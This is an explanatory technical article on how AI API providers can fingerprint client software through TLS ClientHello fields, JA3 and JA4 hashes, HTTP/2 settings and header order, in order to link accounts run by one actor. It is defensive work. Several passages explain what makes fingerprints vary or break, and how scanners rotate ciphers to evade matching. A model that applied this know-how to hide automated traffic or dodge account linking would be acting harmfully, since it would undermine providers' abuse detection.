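# TLS, HTTP and client-library fingerprints of programmatic API traffic

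## What an API server can see of a client without a browser

Client fingerprinting means recognising the software at the other end of a network connection by how it builds its messages. Website operators use it to tell people using browsers from automated programs. It applies equally to application programming interfaces (APIs), which are services that other programs call. A script sends a request and a server returns data, without a web page. Companies that run large AI models sell access to them through APIs. A customer opens an account, receives a secret string called an API key, and puts the key into a program.

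A provider may want to know whether several accounts belong to one actor, meaning one person or organisation. Someone whose account was closed for misuse can open another under a new name, and someone who wants to get around a usage limit can spread the work over ten accounts. Judging whether accounts belong to the same actor is called account linking. The evidence for it includes connection traces, payment details, network addresses and the content of the requests.

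Browsers are only a small percentage of the programs that send HTTP requests, according to the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard *HTTP Semantics*. The rest include command-line tools, household appliances and firmware update scripts.

### One call, step by step

When a Python script asks an AI provider's model to summarise a document, the script itself may be only ten lines long. The provider's client library (its software development kit, or SDK), an HTTP library, an encryption library and the operating system's networking code do the rest, each relying on the next. Each layer contributes its own signals. Some are declared, which means the client describes itself in text that a programmer can usually change. Others are structural, which means they come from how the client builds its messages, such as the order in which it lists its options. To change a structural signal, a programmer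 normally has to reconfigure or replace a library.

The client first opens a TCP connection, which carries all the later traffic. The server sees the network address the packets come from and a counter in each packet, the time-to-live, which every router on the way lowers by one. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, gives the usual starting values as 128 for Windows and 64 for Macs, Linux machines and phones. A packet that arrives with 42 has therefore probably crossed 22 routers from a machine that does not run Windows. The delay between the first packets puts an upper limit on the distance. All of this is structural, but it concerns the machine and its place in the network, and the server learns little from it about the script.

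The client next sets up Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* requires the client to begin with a message called the ClientHello. This message lists the cipher suites (encryption methods) that the client supports, most preferred first. It also lists the mathematical groups the client can use to agree on a key, the signature types it accepts, and optional features called extensions. The ClientHello normally travels unencrypted because the two sides do not share a key yet. Once they have exchanged keys, they encrypt everything that follows.

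Those lists came with the TLS library, and our Python programmer chose none of them. The server picks from what the client offers, so a client that advertises a cipher it cannot run risks a failed connection. Other parts of the ClientHello change every time and can't be used to recognize a client. Each ClientHello contains 32 fresh random bytes, and Rescorla's TLS specification now forbids clients to reuse their key-exchange values from one connection to the next. Fingerprinting methods such as JA3 and JA4 leave out these changing values and condense the stable lists into a short string.

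The client and server agree on a version of HTTP through a TLS extension called Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN). The client lists the protocols it can use, most preferred first, and the server selects one (Friedl, Popov and colleagues, 2014, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation Extension*). For an API call the candidates are usually HTTP/1.1, which sends requests as lines of text, and HTTP/2, which packs them into binary frames and can interleave many requests on one connection. In TLS 1.3 the server encrypts its choice, but the client sends its list unencrypted. The list is another structural signal, though a coarse one. APNIC points out that a client with no ALPN may well not be a browser, but that an offer of HTTP/2 doesn't prove the client is one, since many connected appliances also make that offer.

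If the server selects HTTP/2, the client must send a fixed sequence of 24 bytes and then a SETTINGS frame, which may be empty or may state limits such as the largest frame the client will accept. The standard, *HTTP/2* (Thomson and Benfield, 2022), acknowledges that these values could be used to fingerprint a client, as could the way it manages flow-control windows, assigns priorities and times its reactions. An HTTP/1.1 client sends no SETTINGS frame, so the server gets none of these signals from it.

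Then the request itself arrives, beginning with its headers, short lines that each hold a name and a value. The best-known declared signal is the User-Agent header, in which the client names its software. Command-line tools and HTTP libraries send brief values, such as "curl/8.4.0", the example given in http.dev's reference page *user agent*. An SDK may add headers with its own version and platform. The choice and order of headers are structural signals. APNIC treats a missing Accept-Language header, which states a reader's preferred languages, as a clear indication that no human is at the keyboard. The header's presence does not show that a human is there, because the command-line tool curl sends it in the IETF's example request.

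Declared and structural signals are most useful together, because a mismatch between them can expose a false claim. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to attribute visits to particular AI agents, describes earlier work that exposed bots on a large scale this way. According to the study, the bots were built on simple HTTP libraries but named browsers in their User-Agent headers, and the TLS handshake (the opening exchange that begins with the ClientHello) did not match the browser they named.

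The headers also carry the API key. HTTP is stateless, so under the IETF standard each request must include everything the server needs to authenticate it. This lets a provider link a fingerprint to an account on every call. The body comes last and contains the model name, the prompt, and any settings the caller has chosen. These values describe the task more than the client, but the body's layout also differs slightly between libraries. One library puts a space after each colon in the data, and another leaves it out.

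### What a browser would have added

A website can collect much more information about a client than an API server can, because a browser runs code that the site sends it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) describes the usual method, in which JavaScript in the page collects software versions, screen resolution, fonts and plugins and combines them into a nearly unique identifier. Tools such as cURL cannot execute JavaScript, and an API would have no reason to send any, since its reply is data for a script to parse. The script may well be running on a rented server with no screen.

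Cookies are not much more useful. A cookie is a piece of text that a server asks a browser to store and send back on the next visit, and it is the simplest way to recognise a returning device. An API client can store cookies if its programmer wants it to, but a provider cannot count on this, because the key already authenticates each request and the call works just as well without the cookie.

Without a browser, the provider loses the evidence that varies from user to user. Two copies of the same browser can look different to a website because people have different monitors and fonts. The traces that remain in API traffic are mostly default settings, which are the same for every user of a library version unless the local configuration changes them. Hardly anyone edits the cipher list in a Python installation, for example.

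### Where the encryption ends

In a large service, "the server" described so far is usually at least two machines. An edge server accepts connections from the public, completes the TLS handshake and decrypts the traffic, which makes it the point of TLS termination. It then passes the request to an application server, which checks the key and runs the API's own code. The IETF calls the edge server a gateway, or reverse proxy. It acts as a server to the caller and as a client to the application server.

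When an edge server forwards a request, the application receives the caller's headers and body over a separate connection from the edge server. Any ClientHello or SETTINGS frame on that connection is the edge server's, and the application receives the caller's network address only if the edge server writes it into a header. The connection may also carry requests from many customers, so the IETF forbids a server to assume that two requests on a connection come from the same client program unless the connection is secured and used only by that program.

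Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin*, the manual page for an add-on to an open-source proxy, describes one way to pass handshake information to the application. The plugin computes a JA4 fingerprint from each ClientHello at the edge and logs it with the caller's address. It then adds the fingerprint as a header to every later request on that connection, so that the application can store it with the account. It does not log the original lists of ciphers and extensions, so an analyst cannot later use the log to compute a different fingerprint. AI providers may run different edge software that records more or less detail, but any part of the handshake that the edge server neither stores nor forwards is lost to the application.

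Fayolle and colleagues set up test websites, sent a range of browsers, scrapers and AI agents to them, and recorded network packets separately from the web server's log. They joined the two records by matching the sender's address and port number within a five-minute window. They ended with 1,383 visits but only 1,358 ClientHello messages, because several visits could use one TLS session. The gap is far larger for an API client that keeps its connection open, because hundreds of calls may follow a single ClientHello.

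Some of the test sites in their experiment were behind Cloudflare, a company that operates edge servers for other people's websites. As a result, when a tool without a browser visited, the researchers' server sometimes recorded Cloudflare's traffic instead of the tool's. An API provider is in much the same position when a customer reaches it through a gateway or reseller.

### Software, installation, actor

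According to the Apache Traffic Server manual, a JA4 fingerprint "uniquely identifies TLS clients". Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "client", which can refer to at least three things relevant here.

Fingerprints directly identify the kind of software a client is using. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) defines TLS fingerprinting as a way to identify software from repeatable choices in the handshake without decrypting anything. The identification is often vague. APNIC notes that most custom programs have the fingerprint of their underlying TLS library, so a program written in Go will probably match other Go programs, and the provider will learn the language but not the program's name.

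It can also mean one installation, a particular copy on a particular machine. Every copy has the same default settings, so the usual fingerprints do little to tell copies apart. A TLS feature called session resumption may help. After a handshake, the server can give the client a label for a secret key. If the client presents the label next time and the server accepts it, Rescorla's protocol ties the new connection cryptographically to the old one. In principle, a provider that logged these labels could notice one running program using the API keys of two accounts. This would work only while the client kept the label and presented it, and a script that starts afresh for each job may do neither.

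Account linking tries to identify the actor behind an account, which is the hardest thing to infer from a fingerprint. Suppose a company runs one script on forty servers, and two hundred students each run a copy of the same script from a tutorial. If all 240 installations have the same library versions and configuration, they could send ClientHellos with the same fingerprint, even though they belong to 201 different actors. The API key identifies only the account, not who is behind it.

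### Two ways a link can fail

The students are an example of the first kind of failure, in which unrelated accounts have the same fingerprint and a provider that relies on it wrongly links them. In a starker case from real software, APNIC lists the same JA4 value, labeled "GoLang", for Sliver, an attack toolkit popular with intruders, and Addigy, a commercial product that companies use to manage their Apple devices.

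Fayolle and colleagues found the same thing among their test tools, which produced only 21 distinct JA4 values. The same version of Chrome produced three of these whether a person or the automation framework Selenium controlled it. Among clients closer to API traffic, cURL shared a value with a Python client inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. cURL also shared a value with the download tool wget in about a quarter of the wget connections. This overlap is less reliable because Cloudflare's traffic sometimes replaced traffic from such tools in the data, so the shared value may be Cloudflare's.

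The opposite failure occurs when one actor's accounts show different fingerprints and the provider misses the link. This can happen without any deception. The three values from Chrome came from a single version of the browser, and APNIC lists one value for Chrome's first connection to a site and another for a reconnection. When a client resumes a session, it adds an extension to hold its saved label, so the feature that links two connections may also make their fingerprints differ. An actor's accounts will also have different fingerprints if one runs from Python and another from Go, or if the actor upgrades only half of the machines.

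Some actors change their TLS fingerprints on purpose. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, follows one scanner that offers a single cipher and keeps changing which one. JA3 hashes all its inputs together, so each change produces a completely new fingerprint. APNIC reports that GreyNoise can still track the scanner by ignoring the cipher part of its JA4 fingerprint and comparing the rest. However, the more of a ClientHello a comparison ignores, the more unrelated programs it will match.

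## How TLS fingerprints are computed: JA3 and JA4

A fingerprint uses only some features of a ClientHello, and the choice of features determines which API clients a provider can tell apart. JA3 and JA4 both have public instructions with a worked example that anyone can check with a hash calculator.

Ristic (2009), in *HTTP client fingerprinting using SSL handshake analysis*, found that the cipher list was often enough to guess a client's make, and suggested comparing it with the User-Agent to expose attack tools that pose as browsers. Brotherston (2015), in *Stealthier Attacks and Smarter Defending With TLS Fingerprinting*, proposed using handshakes to spot certain kinds of outgoing connection without a list of network addresses. JA3's inventors credit his research as their starting point.

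### JA3: five fields and one hash

John Althouse, Jeff Atkinson and Josh Atkins released JA3 in 2017 while working at the software company Salesforce. They wanted a fingerprint that depended on the client program and not on the site it was calling. Althouse explains in *Open Sourcing JA3* why they could not hash the whole ClientHello. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different string. The ClientHello contains random bytes, so a hash of the full message would be different on every connection. The message also usually contains the site's name, in an extension called Server Name Indication (SNI), so the hash would also depend on the site.

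JA3 therefore uses only five fields: the TLS version, the ciphers, the extensions, the elliptic curves and the curve point formats. "Elliptic curves" is an older name for the key-exchange groups, and a point format is a way of writing down a point on a curve. TLS assigns every option a number. JA3 writes these numbers in decimal, in the order the client sent them, with hyphens inside a field and commas between fields. The published example has these values:

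| Field | Numbers in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TLS version | `769` | TLS 1.0, so the example comes from an old client |
| Ciphers | `47-53-5-10-49161-49162-49171-49172-50-56-19-4` | Twelve ciphers, starting with the one the client prefers, number 47, which uses AES encryption with a 128-bit key |
| Extensions | `0-10-11` | 0 is SNI, 10 holds the list of curves and 11 holds the list of point formats |
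| Elliptic curves | `23-24-25` | Curves with sizes of 256, 384 and 521 bits |
| Curve point formats | `0` | Uncompressed |

Joined with commas, the five fields form one string that starts with `769,47-53` and ends with `23-24-25,0`.

The JA3 fingerprint is the MD5 hash of this string, `ada70206e40642a3e4461f35503241d5`. The string must contain plain hyphens to produce this hash, as in the copy of the instructions on the package site of Zeek, a network monitoring tool. Althouse's blog posts display longer dashes, which are different characters and give a different hash. If a client sends no extensions, the last three fields are empty and the string ends in three commas.

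JA3 records which extensions a client sent but not their contents, except for the curves and point formats. The hash therefore depends on whether the client sent the SNI extension, but not on the site name inside it.

JA3's inventors chose MD5 for convenience. Althouse's *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S* says that the string needs shortening because a ClientHello can list any number of ciphers, and that even very old firewalls can compute MD5. Cryptographers stopped trusting MD5 for signatures because an attacker can construct two texts with the same hash. That hardly matters for JA3, since anyone who wants to match another client's fingerprint can just send the same lists. Althouse concedes that a fuzzy hash, which gives similar outputs for similar inputs, would have been better, and he recommends storing the whole string next to the hash.

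### GREASE: random values that mean nothing

Some clients add meaningless values to these lists. TLS requires a server to skip any option it does not recognise, so that clients can offer new options without breaking old servers. Some buggy servers reject the connection instead, and the bug goes unnoticed until a new option comes into use and connections fail.

*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves sixteen values, from 0A0A to FAFA in hexadecimal, that will never stand for a real option. A client may pick some at random and insert them among its ciphers, extensions, groups, signature algorithms, TLS versions or ALPN protocols. A server that mishandles unknown values then fails early, before the bug has spread.

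If a fingerprint included GREASE values, one program would have many fingerprints. A client that adds one random GREASE value to its ciphers and another to its extensions could send 256 (16 × 16) different combinations. JA3 and JA4 both drop GREASE values before hashing, and JA4 also leaves them out of its counts.

Ignoring GREASE discards some evidence from both fingerprints, because GREASE is optional and its presence is a clue to which software is connecting. Benjamin also warns that an implementation that fails to choose its GREASE values at random could be fingerprinted, perhaps even down to individual users. Such a flaw would be useful for linking accounts, but a provider could notice it only by keeping the original ClientHello.

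### How Chrome's shuffled extensions broke JA3

In January 2023 Chrome connections began to arrive with their extensions in random order. The reason resembles the one for GREASE. Adrian (2022), in *Intent to Ship*, the proposal to Chrome's developers, argues that a fixed order encourages server developers to recognise Chrome and rely on its current behaviour, which makes TLS harder to change. TLS 1.3 allows any order, except that the pre_shared_key extension must come last. According to *Add an option to permute ClientHello extension order*, a note in the source code of Google's TLS library, BoringSSL, the library draws a new order for each connection and keeps it if the client has to send a second ClientHello on that connection.

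Shuffling the extensions defeats JA3 because JA3 hashes them in the order sent. Even the three extensions in the 2017 example, 0-10-11, can be ordered six ways, giving six possible MD5 values. Chrome sends many more extensions, and in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, Foote, Kumar and Woodson of Fastly, which runs edge servers, put the number of possible orders at nearly 15 factorial, or about a trillion. Practically every connection therefore has its own JA3 value. From 20 January 2023, they saw a sharp fall in the share of Chrome clients with the previously most common JA3 value.

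API clients do not run Chrome, but shuffling has also spread to other TLS software. In April 2023, the developers of GnuTLS, a general-purpose encryption library, were reviewing a patch that shuffles the extension order. Ueno (2023), in *added clientHello extension permutation*, reported that the only failures came from tests that expected a fixed order, and suggested an option to turn shuffling off. A provider that relies on JA3 will see a stable value from an API client whose library keeps a fixed order, but many unrelated values from one whose library shuffles.

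A fingerprinting tool can solve this problem by sorting the extension numbers in ascending order before hashing them. All six orders in the small example then become 0-10-11 and produce the same hash.

### JA4, field by field

Althouse published JA4 later in 2023, along with companion methods such as JA4H, which covers HTTP headers. The *JA4* specification sorts both the extensions and the ciphers, and works through this fingerprint, which APNIC lists as a value for Chrome:

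`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1`

Underscores divide it into three parts, JA4_a, JA4_b and JA4_c. An analyst can read JA4_a directly.

| Characters in JA4_a | Meaning in the example | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| t | TLS over TCP | "q" for QUIC, the transport under HTTP/3; "d" for DTLS, a form of TLS that can run over UDP |
| 13 | TLS 1.3 | The highest version in the supported_versions extension, or the message's own version field if that extension is missing |
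| d | The client sent a server name (SNI) | "i" if it sent none, as when it calls a bare IP address |
| 15 | Fifteen ciphers | Two digits, without GREASE values |
| 16 | Sixteen extensions | Two digits, without GREASE values but with SNI and ALPN |
| h2 | The client's first choice is HTTP/2 | First and last character of the first ALPN value, so "http/1.1" becomes "h1"; "00" if there is no ALPN |

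JA4_b covers the ciphers. In the worked example the client sent them in this order, with the codes in hexadecimal:

`1301,1302,1303,c02b,c02f,c02c,c030,cca9,cca8,c013,c014,009c,009d,002f,0035`

The codes are the same ones JA3 uses in decimal: 002f is the cipher 47 from the older example. The tool sorts them:

`002f,0035,009c,009d,1301,1302,1303,c013,c014,c02b,c02c,c02f,c030,cca8,cca9`

It then applies SHA-256, a newer hash function than MD5, and keeps the first twelve characters of the result, `8daaf6152771`.

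JA4_c covers the extensions and the signature algorithms, which are the types of digital signature the client accepts. The client sent sixteen extensions. The tool removes SNI (0000) and ALPN (0010), because JA4_a already accounts for them, and sorts the other fourteen:

`0005,000a,000b,000d,0012,0015,0017,001b,0023,002b,002d,0033,4469,ff01`

To the end of this list it attaches an underscore and the eight signature algorithms, which it leaves in the client's order:

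`0403,0804,0401,0503,0805,0501,0806,0601`

The first twelve characters of the combined string's SHA-256 hash are `e5627efa2ab1`. A sample near the start of the specification ends in `b186095e22b6`, but the specification doesn't give the lists for it, so the worked lists are better for testing a new JA4 tool.

Twelve hexadecimal characters allow 2⁴⁸ values, about 280 trillion. Among a million different cipher lists, the chance that any two would have the same JA4_b by accident is only about 0.2%. Two API customers with the same JA4_b have therefore almost certainly sent the same set of ciphers, but it remains unknown how many other people's software sends that set too.

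The readable part of a JA4 fingerprint can be informative without a database. APNIC's value for the client of SoftEther, a VPN product, begins `t13d880900`, which means the client offers 88 ciphers and no ALPN. Partial matches can also help identify a client's TLS library. The Go programs Sliver and Addigy share the value `t13d190900_9dc949149365_97f8aa674fd9`, and APNIC gives `t13d191000_9dc949149365_e7c285222651` for Evilginx, a phishing tool. Evilginx has the same JA4_b value but one more extension, which suggests that it uses Go's TLS library with a different configuration.

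GREASE values can also appear in ALPN. Suricata, an open-source network monitor with its own JA4 code, checks whether a two-byte ALPN value is GREASE before recording it. Without such a check, one client could produce several JA4_a values.

### What each method keeps

Each method keeps details that the other discards.

| Feature of the ClientHello | JA3 | JA4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Nothing | TCP, QUIC or DTLS |
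| TLS version | The old version field, which reads 771 for both TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 | The highest version on offer |
| Ciphers | Full list in the client's order | Full list, sorted |
| Extensions | All codes in the client's order | All codes, sorted |
| Key-exchange groups | Full list in the client's order | Only whether the client sent a list |
| Curve point formats | Full list in the client's order | Only whether the client sent a list |
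| Signature algorithms | Only whether the client sent a list | Full list in the client's order |
| Application protocols (ALPN) | Only whether the client sent a list | The first protocol, abbreviated |

Sorting the ciphers discards their order, which shows the client's preferences. If two programs offer the same fifteen ciphers but one prefers AES and the other ChaCha20, they have the same JA4_b. The designers accepted this because they had found that programs differ more in which ciphers they list than in how they order them. Sorting also means that bots can't change their JA4_b by rearranging their ciphers, as they can with JA3. However, it discards information that could help link accounts. If a programmer sets an unusual cipher order by hand, every account that runs the program shares that order, but JA4 doesn't record it.

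A provider can learn more about a client by computing both fingerprints than by computing either alone. If connections using one API key all share the same JA4 but each have a different JA3, the client is probably shuffling its TLS extensions, which narrows down which library it uses.

JA4 also leaves out the list of key-exchange groups. Under the specification, the hash includes only the code 000a, which shows that the client sent a list of groups but not which ones. Suppose a library upgrade adds X25519MLKEM768 (code 4588), a common post-quantum group, meaning a method of agreeing on a key that should withstand quantum computers. If the client's groups change from 29-23-24 to 4588-29-23-24, its JA3 changes completely. Its JA4 stays the same as long as the ciphers, extension codes and signature algorithms don't change.

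JA4's stability here helps a provider follow one customer over time, but it also means that JA4 cannot separate customers who have upgraded from those who haven't. If two accounts gained the new group on the same afternoon, that would be interesting evidence, but JA4 alone would not show it.

JA4 can still change, because an upgrade may also add post-quantum signature algorithms, which enter JA4_c. Message length can change it too. Some libraries add a padding extension (code 0015 in the worked example) only when the length of the ClientHello would otherwise fall within a certain range. A post-quantum key adds more than a thousand bytes and can push the message past that range. The library then omits the padding extension, which lowers the extension count by one and changes JA4_c.

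### Several values from one program

The same program on the same machine can have several fingerprints without any upgrade. The simplest cause is a missing server name. For programs that use the networking code built into Windows 10, Althouse gives one JA3 value beginning `72a589da` for calls to an IP address and another beginning `a0e9f5d6` for calls to a domain. The values differ because the client sends the server name extension (SNI) only when it calls a domain, and JA3 includes the extension's code in its hash.

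JA4 limits the effect because neither of its hashes includes SNI. If the client in the worked example connected to an IP address, the "d" would become "i" and the extension count would fall to 15, giving `t13i1515h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1`, but both hashes would stay the same. Public APIs have domain names, so this variation should be rare among ordinary callers.

If a programmer switches off HTTP/2 and the client offers only HTTP/1.1, JA4_a ends in "h1" instead of "h2". JA3 does not change, because the client still sends the ALPN extension and JA3 does not use its contents.

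Session resumption affects both. In TLS 1.3 the extension that carries the saved label is pre_shared_key, number 41 in decimal and 0029 in hexadecimal. In JA3 the number 41 appears at the end of the extension field and the MD5 hash changes. In JA4 the count goes up by one and JA4_c changes, while JA4_b remains the same. APNIC's values for Chrome over QUIC show the pattern:

- first connection: `q13d0310h3_55b375c5d22e_cd85d2d88918`
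- reconnection: `q13d0311h3_55b375c5d22e_3512bcbbc9ec`

APNIC's table also has a pair for Chrome over TCP, in which JA4_c changes from `e5627efa2ab1` to `9b887d9acb53`. The extension counts in that pair look wrong. Both values start with `t13d1518h2`, which indicates eighteen extensions, but another table in the same article lists sixteen for the first connection. Sixteen is consistent with the specification, because the hash `e5627efa2ab1` covers fourteen extension codes and leaves out only SNI and ALPN, which the count includes. A provider that filtered for exact matches of the value with 18 would miss the client.

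How often resumption changes an API client's fingerprint depends on how the program runs. A script that starts afresh for each job usually shows only its first-connection fingerprint, while a service that runs for weeks may alternate between two fingerprints. One actor could easily run both kinds of program with the same library on different accounts, and a provider that compared only each account's most frequent fingerprint could miss the link between the accounts.

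A client's JA4 value changes almost entirely over QUIC. Chrome's QUIC values above list three ciphers, compared with fifteen over TCP, because QUIC requires TLS 1.3 and the client has no reason to offer older ciphers. The hashes in JA4_b and JA4_c also differ, and nothing in the strings suggests that they come from one browser. JA3 had no provision for QUIC. Stevens, in *What is TLS Fingerprinting?*, describes CYU, a separate method that Caleb Yu proposed during an internship at Salesforce to fill the gap. An API client that uses HTTP/3 for some calls and HTTP/2 for others will have at least two JA4 values, and the provider has to use its own logs to link them.

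### Raw strings and near-matches

Comparing two hashes shows whether the lists behind them are identical, but not how similar they are. For example, the specification hashes the fourteen extension codes from the worked example with the signature algorithms, which gives `e5627efa2ab1`, and again without them, which gives `6d807ffa2a79`. An analyst who has only these two hashes cannot tell whether the clients differ in one respect or in every respect.

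The raw form, JA4_r, avoids this problem by printing the sorted lists instead of their hashes. For the worked example, it begins `t13d1516h2_002f,0035,009c` and is 195 characters long, compared with 36 for the hashed form. Suppose one account always shows the worked example's fingerprint, and another shows the same JA4_b but an unfamiliar JA4_c. The analyst may find from the raw strings that the second account's extension list has one extra code, 0029 (pre_shared_key), which means the client is resuming a session. Removing that code and hashing the rest again gives `e5627efa2ab1`, which matches the first account's JA4_c.

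If the extra code belonged to some other extension, the analyst could still measure how similar the two clients are. The worked example has fourteen extension codes and eight signature algorithms in JA4_c, so a client with one more extension would match it on 22 of 23 entries. That client could well be another version of the same library, or the same version with one setting changed.

Two further forms preserve the client's order. JA4_ro prints the lists as sent, including SNI and ALPN but without GREASE, and JA4_o is the hashed version. If a client shuffles its extensions, its JA4_o changes between connections, as its JA3 does. If a client uses a fixed order, both forms retain the preferences that sorting removes.

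Raw strings also help to catch errors in the tools. In October 2021 Fastly's security staff noticed that ja3er, a public JA3 database, computed different hashes from their own software for the same clients. They found that ja3er was dropping the Application-Layer Protocol Settings extension (code 4469 in the JA4 example). Stevens and his colleagues then built a test client that gave them exact control over the ClientHello, sent the same ClientHello to both systems and compared the full strings. They found that ja3er also recorded the curve x448 as 1035 instead of its official number, 30. Either error would make one program look like two to anyone who combined values from both systems, and the MD5 hashes alone could not have revealed the cause.

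These comparisons are impossible with logs that hold only hashes, such as the Apache Traffic Server plugin's. An analyst can look up a hash in a table of known lists, but cannot recover a list that nobody has recorded, and custom clients are the most likely to send such a list. Even JA4_r omits the key-exchange groups, so a provider that wants to compare those needs to store the JA3 string or the ClientHello itself.

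## HTTP/2 settings, header order and SDK labels

Two Python scripts, one calling OpenAI and the other Anthropic, can easily have the same TLS fingerprint. Both companies' Python libraries use the same HTTP library, which leaves the handshake to Python's built-in TLS module. To tell such programs apart, a server has to look at what they send after the handshake: the HTTP/2 settings (if any), the headers and the labels the SDK adds.

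### The HTTP/2 fingerprint

Shuster (2017), in *Passive Fingerprinting of HTTP/2 Clients*, proposed a fingerprint made from what a client does when it opens an HTTP/2 connection. Shuster worked at Akamai, which runs edge servers for other companies' websites. The abstract of the talk, archived as InfoconDB's *Passive Fingerprinting of HTTP/2 Clients* (2017), mentions more than 10 million connections and over 40,000 different User-Agents. The fingerprint has four parts, separated by vertical bars:

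`SETTINGS|WINDOW_UPDATE|PRIORITY|pseudo-header order`

HTTP/2 divides a connection into streams, each carrying one request and its response. The client states its limits in a SETTINGS frame as pairs of identifiers and values. Identifier 3, for example, limits how many streams the server may open at once, and identifier 4 limits how many bytes the server may send on one stream before waiting for permission to send more. A separate limit for the whole connection starts at 65,535 bytes, and the client can raise it with a WINDOW_UPDATE frame. The client uses PRIORITY frames to indicate which responses the server should send first.

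Shuster's table gives this value for curl 7.54.0:

`3:100;4:1073741824|1073676289|0`

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SETTINGS, identifier 3 | `100` | The server may open up to 100 streams at once |
| SETTINGS, identifier 4 | `1073741824` | The server may send 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) on a stream before waiting |
| WINDOW_UPDATE | `1073676289` | The client raises the limit for the whole connection by this many bytes |
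| PRIORITY | `0` | The client sent no PRIORITY frames |

Curl's WINDOW_UPDATE value plus the 65,535 bytes that every connection starts with is exactly 2³⁰, because curl's developers used one limit for both the stream and the connection. OkHttp, an HTTP library for Java and Android, shows the same pattern with a smaller limit. Its value is `4:16777216|16711681|0`, and 16,711,681 plus 65,535 is 16,777,216. For these two clients, the second part of the fingerprint adds almost no information to the first. Chrome 58 used different limits, allowing 6 mebibytes per stream and 15 for the connection.

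Shuster found that the first three parts did not vary enough between clients, so he added a fourth, the order of the pseudo-headers. An HTTP/2 request begins with four pseudo-headers, which hold the method, the server's name (`:authority`), the scheme (normally https) and the path. A client can send them in any of 24 orders. trickster.dev's *Understanding HTTP/2 fingerprinting* abbreviates each to its first letter, so the order in the Chrome 62 request in Shuster's slides would be written `m,a,s,p`. His table has no column for this order, so the curl value above lacks its last part.

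PRIORITY frames can make unrelated software look alike. In trickster.dev's notation, `9:0:7:1` means that stream 9 depends non-exclusively on stream 7, with a weight of 1. Shuster's entry for nghttp2, a command-line client built on an HTTP/2 library of the same name, has five of these frames, for the same five streams as Firefox 54. Four of the five weights match. The fifth is 20 for nghttp2 and 201 for Firefox, but the slide may be missing a digit. The current HTTP/2 standard deprecates this way of setting priorities, so newer clients have little reason to send the frames.

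As with JA3, small differences in notation can make a comparison fail. Shuster's rule is to write 0 when a client sends no WINDOW_UPDATE frame, but his nghttp2 entry has 00. A demonstration page from LRZ, a computing centre near Munich, adds two parts to the string, one for the HEADERS frame and one for additional WINDOW_UPDATE frames. A provider would have to remove those two parts from the page's strings before comparing them with Shuster's four-part strings.

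Like a TLS fingerprint, the string identifies software clients and, in the words of the slides, "NOT end users".

### Which clients use HTTP/2

Much of the software that calls APIs uses HTTP/2 only if a programmer turns it on, so it has no HTTP/2 fingerprint by default. The table lists the usual defaults for encrypted connections and the TLS library that builds the ClientHello.

| Client | TLS library | HTTP version by default |
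|---|---|---|
| Python: httpx and HTTPX2 | Usually OpenSSL, through Python's `ssl` module | HTTP/1.1 |
| Python: requests | The same | HTTP/1.1 |
| Python: aiohttp | The same | HTTP/1.1 |
| Node.js: built-in `fetch` | OpenSSL | HTTP/1.1, at least up to Node 24 |
| Go: `net/http` | Go's own | HTTP/2 |
| Java: built-in `HttpClient` | Java's own | HTTP/2 |
| Rust: reqwest | Depends on the version and build options | HTTP/2 |
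| curl | Depends on the build, often OpenSSL | HTTP/2 |

Where the table says HTTP/2, the client still falls back to HTTP/1.1 if the server doesn't support the newer version.

HTTPX2 matters most to AI providers. The software company Pydantic maintains it as a continuation of httpx, a popular Python library whose development had slowed. *httpx2 2.9.1* (Christie, 2026) lists HTTP/2 support as an optional extra that users must install separately. According to Pydantic's documentation, programmers must also turn it on by passing `http2=True`, because the maintainers consider their HTTP/1.1 code more robust. The original httpx also leaves HTTP/2 off by default, according to the copy of its manual in Debian's *http2.md*.

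OpenAI now builds its Python library on HTTPX2. *OpenAI Python SDK 3.0.0*, a post on the company's developer forum, described the switch on 11 August. Anthropic made the same switch in version 1.0.0 of its Python library on 20 August, according to a release note by Pydantic (2026). Both libraries should therefore use HTTP/1.1 and have no HTTP/2 fingerprint unless a customer supplies an HTTP client with HTTP/2 turned on.

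The companies' JavaScript libraries use the `fetch` function of whatever runtime the program runs in, so their HTTP version depends on the runtime. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the Bun runtime. eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* describes intercepting traffic from Claude Code 2.1.39 just before encryption and finding that its requests to the model used HTTP/1.1.

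These defaults make an HTTP/2 fingerprint informative when it appears. If a request carries the labels of OpenAI's Python library but arrives over HTTP/2, either the programmer changed the HTTP client or the call came through a gateway or reseller. Few customers are likely to change the client, so two accounts that both send such requests have more in common than two ordinary users of the library. Pydantic says a future release may turn HTTP/2 on by default, which would make the fingerprint much less informative.

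HTTP/1.1 also gives a provider more handshakes to examine. Pydantic's documentation has a test script that downloads twenty Wikipedia pages using ten threads. In the sample output, the script opened eight connections with HTTP/1.1 and one with HTTP/2. A program that made twenty API calls the same way over HTTP/1.1 would usually send eight ClientHellos, and the provider could check whether they all match.

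One library can use several transports. In asynchronous programs, OpenAI's Python library can use aiohttp instead of HTTPX2's networking code. For the Realtime API, which handles live audio and text, it uses a third package, websockets. A single account could therefore show different header orders, and perhaps different TLS fingerprints, depending on which part of the API it calls.

### Header order and capitalisation

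The order and capitalisation of an HTTP/1.1 client's headers also give clues about which library it uses. Libraries differ in both because neither affects the meaning of most headers.

eunomia-dev published a Claude Code request to Anthropic's Messages API, the address to which programs send their prompts. Its header names come in this order:

`Accept,Authorization,Content-Type,User-Agent,X-Stainless-Arch,X-Stainless-Lang,X-Stainless-OS,X-Stainless-Package-Version,X-Stainless-Runtime,X-Stainless-Runtime-Version,X-Stainless-Timeout,anthropic-beta,anthropic-version,x-app,Host,Accept-Encoding`

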